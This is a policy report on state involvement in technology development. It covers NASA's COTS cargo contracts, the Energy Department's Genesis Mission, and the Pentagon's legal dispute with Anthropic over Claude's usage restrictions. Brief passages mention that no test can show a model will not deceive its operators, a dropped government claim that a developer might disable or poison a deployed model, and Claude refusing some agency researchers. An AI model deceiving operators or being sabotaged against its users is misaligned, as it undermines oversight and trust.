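NASA started Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) because it needed a new way to get cargo to the International Space Station. The agency had relied on the Space Shuttle to build and supply the station. On 1 February 2003 the Shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. In January 2004 President George W. Bush announced that the remaining Shuttles would finish the station and then retire in 2010, and he told NASA to acquire cargo transport as soon as practical. Russian, European and Japanese cargo craft together could not carry enough.

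NASA had considered private deliveries before. In August 2000 it gave four small companies a total of $902,000 to study emergency flights to the station, but it dropped the wider programme in 2002. It returned to the idea because it was about to lose its own vehicle. Bush had already given his order nine months before a private team won the $10 million Ansari X Prize, in October 2004, by twice flying a crewed craft to the edge of space. Supporters of commercial spaceflight often credit the prize for the change, and it may have made small companies more credible.

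Michael Griffin, who became NASA's head in April 2005, set aside a fixed $500 million over five years for commercial cargo. He had previously run In-Q-Tel, an investment fund for the CIA, and wanted NASA to act like an investor. The 1958 law that founded NASA allowed it to enter into "other transactions" besides ordinary contracts, and the agency's lawyers used that clause to pay companies outside the usual purchasing rules. Many of NASA's engineers considered the programme secondary to Constellation, a government rocket and capsule meant for the Moon.

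### How the milestone contracts worked

In January 2006 NASA asked companies for proposals to carry cargo to orbit. It specified how much should arrive each year, including about 8,400 kilograms of pressurized cargo, and let the companies choose the size of the craft, the number of flights and the launch site. Twenty companies responded. Alan Marty, a venture capitalist NASA had hired to help judge them, told the engineers that a company's ability to raise money mattered even more than its technology.

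On 18 August 2006, three and a half years after the loss of Columbia, NASA signed agreements with SpaceX, then four years old, and Rocketplane Kistler, which was developing a reusable rocket. Each agreement worked like a milestone contract, though legally it was not a contract. It listed events, each with a test of success, a planned date and a fixed payment. The company did the work with its own cash, and NASA paid within days of verifying the result. If a step cost more than planned, the company paid the difference. The company kept the vehicle and nearly all rights to the technology, and NASA could not cancel merely because it had changed its mind.

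The payment schedule in Lindenmoyer, Horkachuck and colleagues (2013), *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) Program Lessons Learned*, shows that NASA still carried much of the risk of failure, though the contract protected it much better from cost overruns. SpaceX's original schedule had 22 milestones worth $278 million. SpaceX earned $23.1 million for a project management plan, $10 million for each of three rounds of private fundraising, and $22 million for a test of several engines together. Each of its three demonstration flights was worth only $5 million. The sixteen milestones listed before the first flight came to $248 million, so NASA could have lost almost nine-tenths of its money if the rocket had never worked.

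| Company | NASA's first offer | NASA's final payments | Company's own money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocketplane Kistler | $207 million | $32 million | $200 million short of the $500 million required | NASA ended the agreement in October 2007 |
| SpaceX | $278 million | $396 million | about $454 million | Cargo reached the station in May 2012 |
| Orbital Sciences | $170 million | $288 million | about $590 million | Cargo reached the station in September 2013 |

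NASA had scheduled the fundraising steps early so that it could end an agreement before spending much. Rocketplane Kistler passed its first technical reviews on time and had inherited a rocket with about 75% of its hardware complete, but it could not find investors. NASA let it combine two fundraising steps into one of $500 million, due in May 2007, and then extended the deadline to July, when the company had only $300 million lined up. NASA sent notice in September, ended the agreement on 18 October and opened a new competition four days later. In February 2008 it awarded the remaining $170 million to Orbital Sciences, an established satellite and rocket company that could pay its share from its own funds.

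Rocketplane Kistler blamed NASA for its failure to raise enough private money. Investors had asked who would buy the flights, and NASA would not promise to. In April 2007 NASA had also announced a $719 million extension of its contract with the Russian space agency. The collapse of the mortgage market that summer made raising money harder still. Alan Lindenmoyer, who managed COTS, largely accepted the point about demand. He concluded that NASA should not expect companies to raise private money unless it was willing to commit to buying the service. In December 2008 the agency ordered 12 flights from SpaceX for $1.6 billion and eight from Orbital for $1.9 billion, although neither company's new rocket had flown yet. COTS had begun as joint funding, and these contracts added purchases on a much larger scale.

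SpaceX had planned to finish its COTS work in September 2009 but needed until May 2012. COTS had begun as a side project, so the delay mattered more after President Obama cancelled Constellation in 2010 and the last Shuttle landed in July 2011. By then, in Hackler's phrase, the cargo companies were "too important to fail". Congress added about $300 million, and NASA offered each company another $118 million for new milestones, mostly extra tests. SpaceX had proposed some of these tests in 2006, but NASA had cut them to save money. Lindenmoyer and colleagues credit the tests with helping SpaceX's Dragon capsule reach the station at its first attempt, and they may well be right. Even so, the government ended up paying more than the original fixed price once it had no other way to get what it needed.

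### What Falcon 9 cost

The strongest evidence for milestone contracts is the cost of Falcon 9, the rocket that SpaceX developed under COTS. NASA estimated what the rocket would have cost under its usual methods, using a computer model that predicts cost from a vehicle's weight, technology and its makers' working methods. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) gives a first result of $3.977 billion for a traditional programme and $1.695 billion for a more commercial one. SpaceX said it had spent about $300 million, plus $90 million on an earlier rocket, Falcon 1, that contributed to the design. Zapata's *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program* reports that NASA verified those figures. The claim that SpaceX did the job for a tenth of the price comes from this comparison.

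NASA's own revised estimates don't support the claim. After visiting SpaceX, NASA staff found they had counted some weights in the wrong categories and underestimated how much the design borrowed from Falcon 1 and from parts already on the market. The revised model gave $1.383 billion for a traditional contract with government oversight and $443 million for a fixed-price one. The traditional figure is about three and a half times the actual cost of $390 million.

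The revised traditional estimate still includes about $483 million for a contractor fee, program support and a reserve for unexpected costs, all of which the fixed-price estimate leaves out. Without them, the traditional estimate is about $900 million, roughly twice the fixed-price one. Leaving them out may understate the cost of the traditional method, because under a fixed-price contract the company pays for unexpected costs.

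The model's inputs also assumed some of what people use its results to prove. For the fixed-price case, analysts entered stable requirements, an efficient team and lean management, and for the traditional case they entered the opposite. NASA acknowledged that the model's database contained no commercial projects, and it did not study in detail why the real costs were lower. SpaceX attributed them to having a small workforce, doing most of the work itself and using its buildings fully. It estimated that every dollar it sent to a subcontractor cost it between $3 and $5.

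Orbital worked in nearly the opposite way to SpaceX, so its costs help separate the effect of the contract from the effect of SpaceX's methods. It bought a first stage from Ukraine, cargo modules from Italy and refurbished engines that the Soviet Union had made for its own failed Moon rocket. Including public money for ground facilities, Orbital's rocket and capsule together cost about $1 billion, compared with $850 million for SpaceX's. Orbital's rocket was smaller and its capsule could not bring cargo back, but the total was still below NASA's revised estimate for developing the Falcon 9 alone in the traditional way. So the contract probably did save money, and SpaceX's methods probably saved more. It seems defensible to claim a saving of two to four times on the rocket, but not ten times.

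NASA's next use of fixed prices was less successful. In 2014 it hired Boeing for up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX for up to $2.6 billion to carry astronauts. SpaceX flew its first crew in 2020. Boeing's capsule first carried astronauts in 2024 but returned without them after thruster faults, and Boeing absorbed about $2 billion in losses. The fixed price protected taxpayers from those losses, but NASA still lacked a second working vehicle.

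### Which arrangement fits AI developers

AI developers are much more like SpaceX than Grumman. Grumman's lunar lander, like the bomb, had only one possible customer. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models that they own, as SpaceX sold Falcon 9 launches to satellite companies while it carried cargo to the space station. A milestone contract lets a company keep selling to others, and the prospect of those sales persuades it to invest its own money. A ministry that wanted a model for classified networks, or one trained to find faults in power-station software, could use such a contract. The Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for using AI in science, is a natural place to look for one.

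Public money did more for SpaceX than it would for a leading AI developer. In 2006 the company had fewer than 100 employees, and NASA's $278 million and the credibility it brought changed the company's prospects. To influence an AI developer, a government would do better to offer sites with electricity, secret data or a very large guaranteed order.

Milestones also have to be easy to check, such as whether a capsule reaches the station. A contract could pay for a model that finds a given share of the flaws planted in a test system. A safety milestone would be much harder to write, because nobody has a reliable test that a model will not deceive its operators. Companies paid by milestone would naturally put their effort into the work that earns money.

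The larger difference is control. NASA imposed firm requirements on COTS craft only where they approached the station and its crew, and left the rest to the companies. A government buying an AI service could likewise set strict rules for its own networks and none for the company's other business. That would be enough if the government only needed a capability it lacked, but it would give officials no say over the next model the company planned to train, even if they feared it. Apollo's contracts gave NASA a say over the design, but NASA had engineers who could have done much of the work themselves, whereas few civil servants have ever trained a frontier model.

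A state that buys from a company it doesn't control can also lose the service. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with President Trump, Musk announced that SpaceX would begin retiring Dragon, at the time the only American craft regularly carrying astronauts to the station. He withdrew the threat within hours. NASA had tried to guard against this dependence by paying two suppliers, but only one of the two it paid to carry crews had delivered.

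Apollo could still become the better comparison if a rival did something frightening in public, though one recent shock suggests that this isn't enough. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment. Congress did not respond with a new agency or a programme on Apollo's scale, probably because companies were already paying for the work, whereas in 1961 no company had a commercial reason to go to the Moon.

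## The Genesis Mission at the US Department of Energy

On 24 November 2025, ten months after DeepSeek released R1, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a national Energy Department programme to speed up science with AI. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump asks for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The aim is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. Congress has given the programme little dedicated funding.

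### What the programme does

The department's 17 national laboratories hold decades of experimental data and run some of the world's fastest supercomputers. The order directed the energy secretary to combine their data, computers and instruments into one platform and add AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. He had 270 days to show it working on at least one scientific problem, and the department has since unveiled the platform.

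Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, runs the mission. He explained the method in a February 2026 talk covered by Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). The laboratories already test many ideas by simulating them on supercomputers. Scientists can train a model on past simulations to predict the results of new ones with much less computing. AI agents can then propose a hypothesis, design the experiment, run the simulation and analyse the result.

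The department published a list of 26 "challenges" that month, and by July there were 33. They range from making nuclear power cheaper to designing weapons components. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) describes one project, in which Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company developing fusion power, is building a digital twin of its demonstration machine. The twin is a detailed computer model on which engineers can try out ways of running the machine.

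### Why companies give instead of selling

On 18 December 2025 the Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. All were memorandums of understanding, which record an intention to cooperate and normally do not require either side to pay. According to the department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), each signatory had either answered a request for information or already had a project with the laboratories. Anything they make for the mission has to be "architecture-agnostic", meaning it should not depend on one manufacturer's hardware. The announcement does not include any dollar amounts.

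In February 2026 the department added a consortium, which had about 40 members in July and about 70 by November. IFP, an innovation policy think tank in Washington, reports that the department expects members to contribute computing power, AI tokens, expertise or other in-kind support. In return, they get access to the department's data, expertise and infrastructure. Google promised $40 million in cloud credits and tokens.

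The companies hope their contributions will lead to sales. Nilanjan Sengupta of the technology consultancy Thoughtworks told Host (2026), in *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*, that a company invests first "and then the revenue will flow". In NASA's cargo programme, by contrast, the agency paid first, and investors still wanted a promise of purchases. AI companies can do without that promise because their contributions are small. By November industry had pledged $2.5 billion, less than 1% of what Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta invested in 2025. Spare computing capacity also costs its owner less than the list price.

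### How much of the money is new

| Announced amount | What it consists of | New money from Congress? |
|---|---|---|
| More than $5 billion from federal agencies | Research awards, funding calls, datasets and facilities | Unclear, and some of it depends on the 2027 budget |
| $2.5 billion from companies | Computing, access to models, tokens | No |
| $1 billion from the United States and Japan, half each | Facilities, computing, data and expertise | No |
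| $1.2 billion that the White House requested for 2027 | Unspent money from the 2021 infrastructure law | No, and both chambers rejected it |
| About $434 million in first-year awards | Mostly the department's regular research budget | Mostly no |
| $265 million in the budget law of July 2025 | $150 million for civilian science, $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency | Yes, but it came before the mission existed |

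The $5 billion dates from a summit on 22 July 2026, when the mission spread beyond the Energy Department. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) counts 20 agencies, while the White House said "more than 15". The Pentagon expected to commit over $200 million in the 2026 budget year and more than $1.3 billion in the 2027 budget year, which had not yet begun. The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, offered more than $400 million for test beds and $100 million for datasets. These pledges make up about $2 billion of the total. Much of the rest may be for work that the agencies would have funded anyway.

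Trump's executive order started the Genesis Mission but could not appropriate money for it, and the order applies only as far as funds are available. According to IFP, most of the money for the awards comes from the Energy Department's regular appropriations, and the challenges largely draw on existing laboratory projects.

In April 2026 the White House asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of AI and Quantum to oversee the mission. The money would pay for operating three AI supercomputers, upgrading the laboratories that house them, and quantum computing. It would come from funds that Congress had set aside for hydrogen projects, according to *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026). The House did not fund the new office. In November the Senate's draft bill allowed up to $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three offices, according to FedScoop's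 *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The laboratories are running on temporary funding at 2026 levels, which expires on 11 December. Gil told FedScoop that Congress is his top priority.

E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* reports that the department received more than 5,000 applications for the first round and selected 278, or about one in eighteen. Universities lead 168 of those projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations four. Most awards are small. The five at the University of Wisconsin are worth $500,000 to $750,000 each and last nine months, according to UW–Madison (2026). The largest is $60 million over three years for nuclear energy. In October the department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million and six more small ones. It counts 297 projects in the first year, one more than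 its two announcements add up to. The $434 million figure comes from UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*, which cites *Science News*.

Japan became the first foreign partner on 4 June 2026. Its $500 million share and the matching American share are estimates of the resources each country brings, as Gil explained in FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts* (2026). Twelve American laboratories and a dozen Japanese institutes are working on 11 of the challenges. The two governments agreed to give each other's researchers the same permissions as their own but had not settled how to share important data.

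### The argument over research cuts

Critics object that the administration promoted AI for science while trying to cut science funding. The 2027 budget request would have reduced the Energy Department's Office of Science by 13%, to $7.1 billion, and the National Science Foundation by 55%, from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House official now at Vanderbilt University, told Tech Policy Press that the first $300 million for the challenges was "a good thing to do" but that the cuts worried him. The journalist Adrian Cho reported that some scientists had feared since the autumn of 2025 that the department would carve its new AI office out of the Office of Science.

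In an interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission. Congress's decisions partly support him. It gave the Office of Science $8.25 billion for 2026, slightly more than the year before, although the president had asked for a 14% cut, and the House has proposed a further rise for 2027. But the department did plan to shift funds. *Energy and Water Development* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) quotes its justification for cutting biological and environmental research by more than half: the request "reduces lower priority efforts while focusing support on the Genesis Mission". Congress has not agreed to that cut.

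Even with a flat budget, new awards take money from other work unless they pay for work the laboratories would have done anyway. The first-year awards equal about 5% of the Office of Science's budget, so the amount diverted so far is probably modest. It would have been much larger if Congress had accepted the budget request.

### Whether the state gets a frontier model

There is no public evidence that the mission is training a frontier model. Trump's order calls for "domain-specific foundation models", large models trained on data from one scientific field that researchers then adapt to particular tasks. IFP expects many of the challenges to need such models because general chatbots will not be enough. One of the Wisconsin awards will fund research on how a model can learn from several areas of physics at once, with a budget that would pay for a tiny fraction of a frontier training run.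 The award winners use models provided by the companies for general abilities. Gil complained in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that people overlook that the mission is "AI for something".

But the department may soon have the hardware. In October 2025 Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, announced Solstice, one of the three supercomputers in the rejected request, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At a third of its rated speed, a machine of that size would perform 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 needed fewer than that for a single training run. The laboratories lack people who have trained such models and the money to run the machine for long on one job. If the government does build its own large model, the most likely place is the National Nuclear Security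 Administration, the part of the department that looks after nuclear warheads, because it works on classified AI, which companies cannot sell to anyone else.

The mission also gives the government no say over the companies' own models. The order told the energy secretary to write rules on who owns and licenses inventions, and on how outsiders must protect the federal data and computers they use. These rules cover only the use of government resources, much as NASA's strict requirements for cargo craft applied only near the space station. Neither the order nor the December announcement gives the government a right to test a company's model before release or to influence what the company trains next. Of the six forms of involvement, the mission has reached joint funding, and only for scientific projects that use AI.

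The government can bargain with its scientific data, which is valuable to AI developers. It could make access conditional on testing rights or a share in the resulting models. IFP warns that the department could instead simply hand money, data and expertise to industry.

### How good the Manhattan comparison is

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weak on funding and even weaker on central control. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took a share of the economy that would now be about $120 billion a year. The agencies' entire $5 billion, spread over more than one year, is about 4% of that. As IFP points out, the Manhattan Project had one goal, whereas Genesis had 26. Groves could also give orders to everyone working on the bomb, but Gil has to coordinate agencies that keep their own budgets and programmes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, is running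 two of its contributions through its own AI centres (NIST, 2026).

The Genesis Mission looks more like the uranium research of 1940 and 1941, when the government spread modest sums over many university teams, than the Manhattan Project that followed in 1942. But because AI companies already have their own data centres, Genesis can achieve its aim of speeding up science without ever growing to the Manhattan Project's scale.

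### Rivalry or a capability jump

Rivalry with China explains the mission better than any new AI capability does. Trump's order opens with "a race for global technology dominance" and mentions no model or test result. Gil also bases his case on competition with China. The timing does not fit a capability jump either, because the sharp fall in OpenAI's loss began in February 2026, three months after the order.

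The main change before the mission began in November 2025 was a new president who was willing to start without waiting for Congress. Rivalry with China alone cannot explain the timing, because officials already worried about China in 2024, when the Biden administration proposed a similar programme, Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology, which never got beyond planning. American officials had likewise worried about Germany for two years before they committed to the bomb. The 2024 proposal also came before DeepSeek's R1, so the R1 shock did not create the idea. AI progress probably helped by making the plan credible to scientists, which was more an enabling condition than a trigger.

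The events of 2026 also test whether a capability jump can deepen a programme that it did not start. The agencies made their pledges in July, after the jump, but Ethan Klein, the White House's chief technology officer, said the expansion had been in development for months. Congress faced a clearer choice when the White House requested its $1.2 billion two months after progress accelerated, and both chambers rejected the request.

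## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the state's legal powers

The companies that joined the Genesis Mission chose what to contribute, on terms they could accept. That same winter one of them, Anthropic, refused terms that the Pentagon insisted on, and the government threatened to compel it. The dispute is the best evidence so far of how an American administration treats an AI developer that it relies on and can't persuade.

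### From favoured supplier to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. According to Breaking Defense, it was the first commercial language model authorized for classified networks. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

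In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every contract for AI services include a clause allowing any lawful use.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it still refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on wartime supply, to make it comply. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

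At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and other heavy users six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and told all military contractors to end any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Agencies began blocking Claude the same day. Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

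### What each side argued

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and their commanders should decide how to fight, that the law already limits them, and that a supplier with its own list of forbidden uses could leave troops without a tool they had planned around. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but objects to a vendor supplying a critical system while reserving control over lawful uses of it.

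Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would protect Americans less than it seemed to. He agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

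So the two sides disagreed about who should settle the cases that the law leaves open. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency (NSA), list the laboratory, the executive, the courts and Congress as candidates. Nguyen favours Congress. That seems right for surveillance, where the gap is in the statutes. It would help less with autonomous weapons, because legislation can't make a model reliable.

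The Pentagon may have objected less to Anthropic's limits than to how publicly the company argued about them, or to its insistence on interpreting them. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its own Pentagon contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance and no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. In a leaked memo, Amodei had dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater." But if OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon was willing to accept similar limits from another company. Anthropic's position was weakest on exceptions to the limits, since no commander would want to phone a company for permission during a battle.

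### Two labels and two courts

Hegseth had applied the label under two statutes. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March and has so far won one case and lost the other.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions count as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of appeals in Washington |
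| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in late November | Permanently blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. In mid-March, Michael had told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. The evidence showed that the company couldn't see, change or stop a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government dropped the claim, which had been its most alarming. Its lawyers then argued that Anthropic might poison a later version, but Lin pointed out that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it.

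She also thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act undercut the label, because using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security. This point is weaker, since an unreliable supplier can make an essential tool. Michael's "very close" email is harder to reconcile with the label, because two days earlier he had called the company an unacceptable threat.

The appeals court in Washington relied on the broader statute. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority held that a supplier need not be hostile to be a risk, and that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain operations even if the company does nothing further to the model. The majority also found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the label. Lin had reached the opposite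 conclusion from the same facts. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. In Lin's account, that agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malicious intent under both statutes.

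The Washington ruling matters more for other developers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that it may let the government use a power traditionally aimed at hostile or compromised suppliers against any American company whose restrictions get in its way. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

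Anthropic's relations with the rest of the government improved within weeks. By April officials wanted access to Mythos, and Amodei held talks with senior White House staff. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that the White House needed the company it had been fighting. The Pentagon instead signed agreements with seven other AI companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He added that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

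Anthropic had told Lin that the full set of bans could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. It nevertheless went public at a value of almost $2 trillion. Its fear may still have been justified, because Lin had blocked the widest ban, which covered contractors' unrelated business, since 26 March.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Hegseth never carried out his other threat, to invoke the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the act in September 1950, early in the Korean War, and let four of its seven titles lapse in 1953, including the one that allowed the government to requisition property.

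| Surviving part | What the president can do | What it could mean for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Title I, priorities | Make a company accept government orders and fill them first | Serve the Pentagon before paying customers |
| Title I, allocation | Direct who gets materials, services and facilities | Gain or lose chips and data-centre capacity |
| Title III, funding | Make loans, purchases and purchase commitments, and install equipment in private plants | Public money for data centres or power supply |
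| Title VII, general provisions | Demand information, and shield companies from antitrust law when they cooperate at the government's request | Report on training runs, or share safety work with rivals |

President Biden's 2023 executive order used Title VII of the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report their largest training runs. Title III suits a willing company, but the government would turn to Title I to compel an unwilling one, and lawyers disagree about whether that would work.

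Hegseth could have meant two things by an order for Claude without restrictions. The easier one is the same model under different terms. Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's version existed only as written terms, so the company would not have had to rebuild anything. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic would have argued that both exceptions applied. The government could have replied that the statute covers anyone capable of doing the work, and that it can rewrite its own rules.

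An order to retrain a model so that it stops refusing certain requests would be a harder case. Retraining looks like making a new product, and Anthropic would probably also claim that the government was forcing it to change what its model expresses. No court has ruled on either kind of order. The criminal penalty for wilful disobedience is at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a company this size, though its executives might worry about the prison term.

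Allocation might give the government more power than priority orders. Frontier developers rent much of their computing from other companies, so an official who can direct data-centre capacity can slow a developer without giving it an order. Before controlling the general civilian market this way, the president must find that the resource is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't meet its needs otherwise.

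Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. The last long renewal, in 2018, ran until 30 September 2025. Hegseth's threat came five months later, so it depended on a further extension. A company facing a new threat would first have to check that an extension was still in force. A few provisions are permanent, including the antitrust shield and the screening of foreign investments.

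### Contracts, exports and seizure

Ending a contract is the simplest step. The government can end almost any contract "for convenience", paying for work done but not for lost future profits. If it ends one for default, the contractor may also have to pay the extra cost of a replacement. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to drop Anthropic but objected to the penalties that went further.

Export controls can hurt a company even if it wants nothing from the government. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to send abroad the weights, or learned numbers, of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, but the underlying law remains. The controls also apply inside the country, because showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens,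 so a strict rule could deny some of a developer's own staff access to its models.

Seizure is the most drastic power, and the leading case on it went against the president. In April 1952, with a steel strike looming during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that he couldn't, because a president's power must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress. Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes. Courts now usually apply the test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, under which a president's power is strongest when Congress approves, weakest when he acts against its will, and uncertain when it has been silent.

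The ruling against Truman's steel seizure is narrower than is often assumed. The court noted that two statutes did allow seizures, and the government admitted that Truman had followed neither. One was a part of the Defense Production Act that lapsed in 1953. The other, in a 1948 law on the military draft, lets the president order articles or materials that Congress has authorized for the armed forces, and take over the plant of a company that refuses. It was written for factories, and a court would have to decide whether an AI model is an "article". But a president who used it could claim Congress's approval, which Truman could not.

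*Youngstown* also gives little protection to a company that the government stops buying from. Anthropic relied on it to argue that Trump had no authority to order every agency to drop Claude. Lin rejected that claim, the only one Anthropic lost outright, and decided the case on free speech and procedural grounds instead.

### Paying the owners and keeping the staff

Even when the government can lawfully take private property for public use, the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay "just compensation," which normally means market value. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property, so the government could have to pay for copying a model's weights as well as for taking buildings. At November's price, buying Anthropic would cost close to $2 trillion, about twice what the United States spends on its military in a year. A temporary takeover would be cheaper, but in 1951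 the court made the government cover the losses of a coal mine it had run to prevent a strike.

An administration in a hurry could seize a developer and let the courts decide the owners' compensation years later. The owners' claim wouldn't stop the takeover, but the expected cost might lead Congress to object.

The staff could do more to frustrate a takeover. Researchers could still resign, and California, where most of them work, doesn't enforce contracts that bar people from joining a competitor. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after its board dismissed Sam Altman, and he was back within days. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) places the Anthropic dispute in a series of disputes that began with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage that Google left after thousands of its employees protested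 in 2018.

Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It is hard to guess how many would resign, since signing a brief requires little sacrifice and good salaries keep people in their jobs. A seized company could also keep running its existing model for a while with far fewer people. A government could therefore accept losing many of them if it only wanted today's model, but not if it wanted to stay at the frontier.

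### The contract terms after June 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump made the Pentagon's position standing policy in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that run national security systems. Jack Shanahan, who founded Project Maven, told Breaking Defense there was "absolutely no question" that its provisions on companies came from the Anthropic dispute.

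One provision bars any company from having the ability to prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on, to disable or degrade it, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to ensure this "through contractual clauses or other means". By Lin's findings, Claude already met most of this requirement because Anthropic had no access to installed models. The wording leaves unclear whether a model trained to refuse some tasks is "degraded", or whether a ban on certain uses counts as the ability to prevent use. After the Washington ruling, the government has a good argument that such training falls under the provision.

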